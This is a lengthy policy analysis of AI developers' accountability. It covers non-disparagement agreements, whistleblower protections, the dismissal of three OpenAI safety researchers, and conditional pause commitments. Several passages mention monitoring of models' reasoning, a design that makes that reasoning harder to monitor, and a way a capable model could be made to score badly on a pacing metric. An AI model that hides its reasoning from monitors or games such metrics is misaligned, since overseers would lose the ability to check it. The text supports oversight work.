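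A company can also punish a critic without using a contract. Barnes mentioned that it might become less willing to collaborate on research or, more harshly, make life difficult for the critic's friends who still work there. She had a particular reason to notice this because METR depends on developers for access. Releasing former employees also does not protect current staff, such as the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

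### Anthropic's agreements

OpenAI's reversal led people to ask about other developers. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee money to sign a secret non-disparagement agreement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*).

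Companies usually offer severance pay to people they dismiss or lay off, so someone who refused Anthropic's terms would typically have lost a payment they had not yet earned. OpenAI put more pressure on people to sign, because it threatened to take away pay they had already earned. Clauses against criticising the company are also common in severance contracts. But a secret agreement not to criticise a company misleads outsiders just as much when the company has paid fairly for it.

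McCandlish at first said that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022, replied that his agreement explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic did not claim never to have offered a confidential agreement, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one. Nanda, who did not think Anthropic had behaved very badly, later reported that the company had released him from the whole agreement.

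Anthropic began removing the terms on 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's release and about a month before Habryka's accusation. Because Anthropic acted before anyone had exposed the terms, its change is somewhat better evidence of good intentions than OpenAI's reversal. But the scandal at OpenAI had made exposure much more likely, and Anthropic did not announce the change until someone accused it.

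Anthropic's general promise was also narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI released most former employees from the ban on criticism altogether, while Anthropic said it would not enforce old agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. A former employee who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying or its leaders' honesty would have had to guess whether that counted as a safety concern.

Anthropic's current rules contain the same limit. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company commits not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It may still offer agreements with such a clause, but the clause can't forbid people from raising those concerns or require them to hide that it exists. Being free to disclose the clause is valuable because outsiders who know about it can read less into a former employee's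 silence. However, Anthropic can change the policy, so people who leave later could face different terms.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The exit terms at other leading developers are much less well known. One former OpenAI employee wrote in 2024 that he was under a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Google's parent company, Alphabet. Such clauses usually restrict poaching staff or customers, and one person's contract does not show what terms Google DeepMind sets for other employees. xAI's standard terms do not appear to be public.

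Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025 an emergency arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop promoting *Careless People*, her critical memoir of the company. She had agreed not to disparage Meta in the severance agreement she signed when she left in 2017. The case did not concern AI safety, and Meta may not ask the same of its AI researchers today. But it weakens the argument that former employees needn't worry about such agreements because enforcing them would make a company look bad.

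A developer that never uses these agreements could say so publicly in one sentence and lose nothing. Every large AI company has had a reason to consider doing this since 2024. A company's silence is therefore slight evidence that it uses them or wants to keep the option, though its lawyers may advise against discussing employment contracts in public.

### What former employees said

The first public criticism after the release contained few revelations. In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise a letter from current and former AI company employees and accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. It found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, about Microsoft's early tests of GPT-4 in Bing. A possible explanation, given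 in the letter, was that confidentiality agreements prevented people from saying more.

Others gave more detail later. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's long-term safety research, answered "no comment" when asked why he had resigned in February 2024. That September he told a US Senate subcommittee that, for long periods, hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models. In June 2025 two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of concerns about the company's leadership and safety culture. According to Nolan (2025), it drew on insiders' accounts, legal documents and press reports.

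It is hard to say how much of this the release made possible. Kokotajlo had never signed, so OpenAI had no ban to lift in his case. Jan Leike, who had led the long-term safety team with Sutskever, publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture on 17 May, six days before the release. Saunders may have decided that Congress needed to know regardless of what he had signed.

Most former employees have said nothing critical in public, and they may have many reasons. Hilton thought most people don't want to disparage a former employer or get involved in controversy, and that some still worried about retaliation. Barnes said many researchers prefer to be seen as neutral experts. She had never worried about losing her equity, but she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

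Former employees' silence is stronger evidence that all is well when more of them would have known about a problem. Suppose each person who knows of one has a 5% chance of speaking publicly. If ten people know, there is a 60% chance that none of them speaks, so their silence is weak evidence. If a hundred know, the chance that none speaks is below 1%. But that chance is so low only if people decide independently, and former employees of one company are usually bound by similar confidentiality agreements. If these forbid them to describe what they saw, all hundred may stay silent about a serious problem.

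## Protection for employees who speak while still employed

Former employees know only what a company was doing up to when they left, and in AI development that knowledge goes out of date within months. Current staff know which test failed this week and whether the company is cutting a safety review short to meet a launch date. They also risk more by speaking, because the company can fire them, and they would then usually lose any unvested equity.

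*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin's source is a letter by members of Congress, who cited *The New York Times*. In October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The employees had apparently found a real weakness, but the executives they told were also trying to meet a launch date.

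A developer surrenders discretion here if it can no longer punish staff for taking such a warning to someone else who might act on it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked developers for four commitments:

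1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and take away no vested pay because of such criticism.
2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

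Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI had met most of the first request twelve days earlier, when it released former staff from their exit agreements. It answered the second by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", but reports to the hotline go to the company rather than to an independent organisation. There has been less progress on the third. The signatories complained of broad confidentiality agreements, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, and developers still use them. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, gave OpenAI credit for changing its exit terms but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of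 AI*.

No leading developer is known to have accepted the fourth request, which would let an employee publish the company's secrets after deciding that the other channels had failed. A careless developer has the most to fear from this, but a careful one could also refuse, because an employee may misjudge a risk and a method for building a dangerous model can't be withdrawn once it is published. The signatories partly addressed this worry by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

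### Reporting inside the company

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Staff can take a concern to a manager, the legal or personnel departments, or an anonymous hotline. The policy forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

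Anthropic described a narrower channel in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy to the executive in charge of it, or to board members if the report concerned that executive. In 2025, xAI wrote in its risk framework that employees could tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google and Meta have general helplines for breaches of their codes of conduct.

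None of these published arrangements appears to give anyone outside the company a right to check how it handled a report. Anonymity also protects people less than it seems to, because the content of a report can identify its author. If only six people saw a test result, managers can guess who complained about it.

OpenAI could send employees' reports directly to the members of its safety committee who don't sit on the company's board, and Anthropic could send them to its trustees. Both bodies depend heavily on managers for information, so hearing directly from staff would help them as well as the person reporting.

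### What the law protects

California's SB 53 contains protections for employees alongside its rules on safety frameworks. An employee who wants to rely on them has to satisfy several conditions:

1. *Have the right job.* The Act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but a contractor does not, and an engineer on another team who notices the same problem may not.
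2. *Report the right subject.* The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.
3. *Tell the right person.* The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.
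4. *Link the report to the punishment.* In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a court can intervene before it decides the case. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter.

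Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would create a federal right for AI whistleblowers but has not become law. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Lawsuit, early court orders, legal fees |
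| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal authorities, Congress, certain people inside the company | Complaint to the Labor Department, then federal court; reinstatement and double back pay |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Set by national law; the employer must justify the punishment |

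Most of the people who build the leading models work in the United States and would probably find the European rules hard to use against an American employer. Some older American laws may help. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, so Anthropic's employees gained that protection when the company listed its shares in November. Federal trade secret law also lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

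### Dangerous but lawful

A company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. Suppose it cuts the testing of a new model from six weeks to one. An employee who objects may have no offence to report, and California's general whistleblower law protects employees only when they suspect a breach of the law. The "Right to Warn" signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient for this reason.

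SB 53 narrows the gap because it lets an employee report a danger even if no law has been broken. But the danger must meet the Act's high threshold for a catastrophe. An employee who expects an AI agent to break into a few companies would have to argue that much worse could follow. The proposed federal law has no such threshold.

A developer can also reduce what its staff may report by promising less. OpenAI's promise to halt development is only in its voluntary framework, so an employee who saw the company break that promise could not simply report a breach of SB 53. The employee would instead have to show reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe.

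Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists independent evaluators such as METR among the people an employee may tell, which matters in the best-known dispute so far.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

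On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two internal advisory groups. The company said publicly the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Each of the three described a different reason for being dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

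Wang said the reason she was given concerned an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. They write that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

The letter also gives their account of the work with outsiders. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. He discussed this work with board members and senior executives, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation.

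OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But it told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests contact with the group was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment to NPR.

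Later reports added detail but did not settle the matter. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a second *Wall Street Journal* article, traces the inquiry to a September news story about Astra. According to that story, OpenAI had used a design that improved the model but made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. In their letter, the three deny being the source and say the story damaged their own work.

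Security staff found that some of the dismissed researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI considered the app unapproved but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The company has not publicly described the information it believes they mishandled.

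On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. No reply appears to be public.

### Protecting secrets or punishing dissent

OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. Its model designs are valuable to rivals and spies, and Free Press Journal reported that police had recently arrested an engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI meeting room. A developer that never disciplined people for mishandling secrets would be a dangerous place to keep a powerful model. But a company could also cite confidentiality to remove internal critics, since outsiders can't inspect secret evidence.

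Most of the known facts fit both explanations. Someone leaking designs might use disappearing messages to hide it, but many security-conscious people use them out of habit. The setting also deletes messages that might have cleared an innocent person. Greenblatt's employer, Redwood, was one of the two organisations OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so staff could have had legitimate reasons to talk to Redwood about the incident without having permission to discuss Astra's design.

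That design shows why the boundary is hard to draw. If it makes a model's reasoning less visible, it is both a trade secret and something safety researchers elsewhere would want to know about. An employee could describe the risk without explaining how the design works, but a specialist might infer a lot from even a careful description.

There is some evidence that OpenAI does not dismiss people simply for disagreeing. In July, 394 of its employees signed a petition on slowing AI development, and hundreds of them evidently kept their jobs. But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than talking to an outside investigator, and the petition revealed no secrets.

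OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier, in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The two disputed cases give staff a reason to be cautious around outsiders, though they are too few to prove a pattern.

The best evidence would be the written rule each person allegedly broke, its date, and what happened to others who broke it. If half the safety team used Signal with outside researchers and OpenAI dismissed only the critics, even a genuine violation would do little to explain the dismissals. If the rule was clear and OpenAI had dismissed people in other departments for the same conduct, its account would be much more convincing. The safety committee could examine this evidence without publishing any secrets.

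A court could do so too, but SB 53 might not help the three much. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, the Act may not protect what he told METR, because METR is not among the recipients it lists. He would have a better claim if he could show that warnings to his superiors had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway.

### Making the protection hard to fake

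Any developer can publish a rule against retaliation, and a careless one may lose little by doing so if its staff don't believe the rule. Suppose ten current employees know a secret that would cost the company $10 billion if it came out. If they distrust the rule, each might have a 1% chance of reporting the secret to someone outside. The chance that at least one does is about 10%, so the expected cost is about $1 billion. That is less than the $2 billion that being trusted was worth in the earlier model, so the careless developer publishes the rule.

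If strong protection raises each person's chance of reporting to 20%, the chance that at least one does rises to 89%. The expected cost is then $8.9 billion, and the careless developer refuses. A dismissal that frightens employees can move a company back to the first case, even if its written policy stays the same. The three researchers warned of this effect at OpenAI. According to NPR, a research leader there told staff that the company does not "terminate employees for raising concerns". But employees who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs can't easily rely on that assurance.

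The four questions from the start show what stronger protection would need.

An employee can start an inquiry but usually can't stop a release, so the employee's report has to reach someone with power over the company, such as California's attorney general or a safety committee.

"Reasonable cause to believe" is a fair standard for triggering protection, because an employee rarely has proof. Vague confidentiality rules can undermine it, since staff may not know whether reporting a danger would break the rules. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A developer that invites evaluators in could list the subjects staff may discuss with them and name someone who can quickly approve others. Anthropic needs such a list too, now that METR staff work in its offices.

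A developer can rewrite its own policy protecting employees who raise concerns, but it often doesn't need to do so to punish a critic. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so the developer can dismiss the critic and claim a different cause. SB 53 makes this riskier by shifting the burden of proof to the employer. A developer could go further and agree that an independent arbitrator must approve the dismissal of any safety employee who has raised a concern in the past year, with pay and vesting continuing until the decision. It could still immediately suspend a suspected leaker's access to secrets. A careless developer would give up more under this agreement than a careful one, because it would lose its easiest way of removing critics as well as some time and money.

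*Would outsiders learn that the company had used or dodged it?* At present, they mostly learn when someone is willing to become the subject of a news story. A developer could publish each year how many safety reports it received, how many led to a change, and how many came from people it has since dismissed. It could also let an outside auditor check these figures against its records. OpenAI could start by answering the House members' question about whether it has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

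## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

Most of the limits described so far restrict only one developer. If a careful company stops developing a dangerous model, a careless rival may build it anyway and take the company's customers, researchers and influence over lawmakers.

### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic gave this reason when it deleted its commitment to pause in February 2026, and repeated it in June in an essay on AI systems that design their successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's view that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to pause for six months. According to Felstead, none did because none could be confident the others would follow.

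How much influence a developer would lose by pausing depends on the size of its lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time to use for safety when it most needs it. On that estimate, a two-month pause would put Anthropic behind a competitor.

A rule fixed today may also prove wrong. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how capable agents misbehave. Strict rules can distort judgment too. GovAI reports that one justification for Anthropic's rewritten safety policy was that crossing a threshold under the old policy was so burdensome that the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it.

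### Why the argument goes only so far

A limit can be narrow or temporary. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in 2026, and both are still among the leaders. In late November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic didn't wait for other companies to do the same, so competition evidently leaves a developer some room to delay on its own.

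However, a limit light enough to survive competition may not slow progress much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues during it. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The delay may still have been worthwhile for the security work.

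Developers can also use the competitive argument to excuse any retreat from a commitment, because some rival nearly always looks less careful. Felstead notes that each developer may believe it is the careful one and conclude that it should keep going. A company that means to use this argument sparingly could say in advance which actions by which rivals would release it from its promise.

Finally, a visible limit may make it easier for others to follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but CA23, a critic, agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

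Amodei adds in a footnote that the effect is weaker, but still present, for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens the main objection, since a careful developer that slips to second place would keep some of its influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related complaint that Anthropic, by racing to stay in front, also pushes its rivals to race.

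### If-then commitments

A conditional commitment binds a developer only if something specified happens. The condition can be a danger or the conduct of rivals.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or development if necessary. In Karnofsky's main example, the capability (the "tripwire") is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could do neither should not even keep the model. In practice, it would probably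 have to pause earlier, when tests showed that the model was close to the tripwire.

People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because those who think it will never arrive expect the rule to require little more than testing. This makes the commitment easier to adopt but weaker as a signal, since a careless developer who doubts the danger also expects to give up little.

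Someone has to judge when a model has reached the tripwire, because no test can determine this conclusively. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon. Developers instead use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show that a model is close.

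Suppose test results leave an even chance that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a pause would cost $5 billion. A developer that judges its own model can conclude that it hasn't, and save the money, without lying. An outside judge who is paid the same either way lacks that incentive, though it may be overcautious or know less about the model. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In one version, an outside auditor tests models for dangerous capabilities, and when one fails, its developer pauses work on it. Other developers are told and pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with.

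Karnofsky's experience suggests that it is hard to keep a trigger when the developer decides whether it has been met. According to GovAI, he led the work on the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which lacks the commitment to pause.

### A game between two developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies the second kind of condition with a mathematical model in which two developers race to dominate a market. Safe work costs *c* per round and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work avoids this cost and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. In each round the developers share a small benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete *W* steps wins a large prize *B*, which they split if they tie. A developer that works unsafely faces a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

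Han and colleagues set *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. If *p* is 50%, their formulas give these average payoffs per round to the developer choosing the row:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Work safely** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Work unsafely** | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each developer gets more from working unsafely, whatever its rival does. Both therefore work unsafely and get 38.5, although they would each get 51 if both worked safely. With this speed advantage, developers tend to choose unsafe work even though safe work would be better for both when *p* is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, they tend to choose safety without help. Below it, both are better off taking the risk.

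Han and colleagues then let the developers make an agreement before the race, which takes effect only if both join. They compare five strategies:

1. Join, and work safely if the other also joins.
2. Do the same, but also punish a partner who cheats.
3. Join and cheat.
4. Stay out but work safely anyway.
5. Stay out and work unsafely.

Developers using the first two strategies work unsafely if the other developer refuses to join the agreement. A developer that refuses therefore gets a payoff of 38.5, instead of the 76.2 it could get against a rival that always works safely. A developer that joins and keeps the agreement gets slightly less than 51, because making the agreement reduces its payoff by a small amount.

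Punishment slows cheats down. In one case, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the partner who punishes it slows from 1 to 0.7 and takes the lead. In another, punishing the cheat reduces the partner's own speed from 1 to 0, so the cheat stays ahead. An outside institution can impose the penalty without slowing the honest developer, so the second strategy is needed only when no institution punishes cheats.

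To see which strategies last, Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. They find that voluntary agreements, backed by sanctions from partners or an institution, lead to good outcomes at every level of risk. At levels of risk where unsafe behavior would otherwise prevail, agreements produce more safe behavior than punishment alone. When risk is low, developers can decline to join an agreement, whereas a penalty for all unsafe work would suppress mutually beneficial risk-taking.

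The result depends on assumptions that fit frontier AI badly. A disaster in the model destroys only the developer's own gains. At *p* = 30%, mutual unsafe work yields 53.9 and mutual safety yields 51, so a 30% chance of disaster is worth taking in the model. Including harm to the public could easily reverse that, making the freedom to stay out look much less attractive. The model also assumes that a partner sees cheating promptly and can punish it, but a company could train an AI system in secret. Finally, the model describes a short race between evenly matched pairs, whereas real developers are few and start from different positions.

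A developer's promise to be careful if its rival is too probably gives the rival a reason to join that an unconditional promise doesn't. But the reason is selfish, so even a careless developer would join. A conditional agreement can therefore protect the public well while revealing little about the companies that sign it.

### What Anthropic will do alone

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" the frontier as controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need.

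Anthropic had already made a conditional offer in its June essay. It wrote that if developers could verify each other's compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided others near the frontier did so too. This is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* called the company short on specifics, though Anthropic had pointed to arms-control treaties on medium-range missiles as a loose model.

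In September Amodei divided the task into three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, letting in embedded evaluators. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support for the legally difficult parts. The third would need agreements with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz found the same division in Anthropic's prospectus. By his reading, Anthropic also tells investors there that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI, which would give the company a strong reason to keep any limit on such work short.

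On 30 November, Anthropic took another step on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the wording, which describes the wait as "an experiment". Amodei wants a law that would require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, about five times as long as the wait Anthropic has accepted alone, and let an agency extend the period.

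Häggström finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless, while Lifland calls it "non-negligible". Lifland's median estimate is that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later if Anthropic kept to the offer throughout the period of rapid progress, and about two months later with the longer wait. Both figures are very uncertain. The 14-day wait is also the first of its kind that a leading developer has tried on itself, so others may learn from it whether the rule is workable.

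Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders couldn't show that this condition had been met, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made a very different conditional promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The usual objection to stopping, that a less careful company would gain the lead, has little force here because the promise applies only when the other project is safety-conscious.

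The Charter leaves unclear when the promise applies. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It names nobody to estimate that chance or to decide whether a rival's values and safety practices are good enough. OpenAI can therefore avoid having to keep the promise by concluding that no rival qualifies, and its managers could sincerely believe this, since companies seldom think their main competitor is more responsible than they are.

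The promise now has some legal standing because the restructuring agreements hold OpenAI's business to the Charter. But an attorney general would struggle to prove a breach when reasonable people disagree about what AGI is. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to say whether it still stands by the promise and how it has prepared to keep it. OpenAI could start by naming a panel to judge whether a rival qualifies.

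### What would make a conditional pledge testable

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". An outsider can test a pledge if it specifies a condition, a way to verify it, who declares that the condition has been met, and a consequence that follows without a new decision by the company.

A November proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closest on the first point. He suggested "common limits" based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers would not go past a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that now read models' written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text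 into smaller pieces than OpenAI's. Smaller pieces are easier to predict, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it is. Scoring predictions per character should remove most of this difference.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make a model much more capable. It could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably score badly on ordinary text. They still think a numerical limit is harder to game than a promise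 to write a good safety case.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's results in reply to OpenAI's. Developers rarely share such data, so this is a small example of one company's disclosure prompting another's.

| Pledge | Condition | Verification | Who declares it met | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional pause | Other leading developers slow down or pause | Required, but no system exists | Left open | Anthropic "expects" to slow down or pause |
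| Anthropic's waiting period | It trains a model that advances the frontier | Embedded evaluators could check | Anthropic | 14 days without using the model for capability research |
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful project is close to AGI first | None stated | Nobody named | OpenAI stops competing and assists, on terms to be agreed |
| OpenAI's proposed common limits | A model reaches an agreed score | Shared measurements | Left open | No further progress until a safety milestone |

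Only the waiting period has a definite consequence today, and Anthropic could end the experiment at any time. A stronger version would have the evaluators decide which models count and require Anthropic to give several months' notice before shortening the wait. If several companies agreed to pause, each could leave a refundable deposit with a third party and lose it if an auditor found that it had kept training. This would be a version of Quek's reducible costs. The deposit would have to be very large to deter a developer that expected to earn billions by cheating.

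### The obstacle in competition law

A good agreement to pause looks a lot like a cartel. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had a good purpose. Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on the design:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
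- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- If the companies promise each other to pause, a court could treat this as an illegal limit on output.

The features that make a pledge testable, such as verification and penalties for leaving, also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that there was an agreement. The companies might not be able to defend a pause by saying it was for safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. AI companies could reply that their case is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought their products, but if they lost, they could have to pay triple damages after years of litigation.

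Even a public offer to pause if others do may carry some risk under competition law. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with analysts to invite a rival to stop competing on price. An offer to pause dangerous research is much easier to justify, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer it vague. Even a sincere developer therefore has a legal reason to write a pledge that nobody can test, so vagueness is weaker evidence of bad faith in this kind of commitment than in others.

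The law doesn't explain everything that is missing, because a company can name its own triggers, appoint an outside judge and publish its measurements without agreeing anything with a rival. For measures that do need an agreement, regulators could say which safety agreements they would tolerate. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, since companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying a law. A careful company would then not have to trust its rivals to stop voluntarily, but it would still depend on the government to catch any that didn't.
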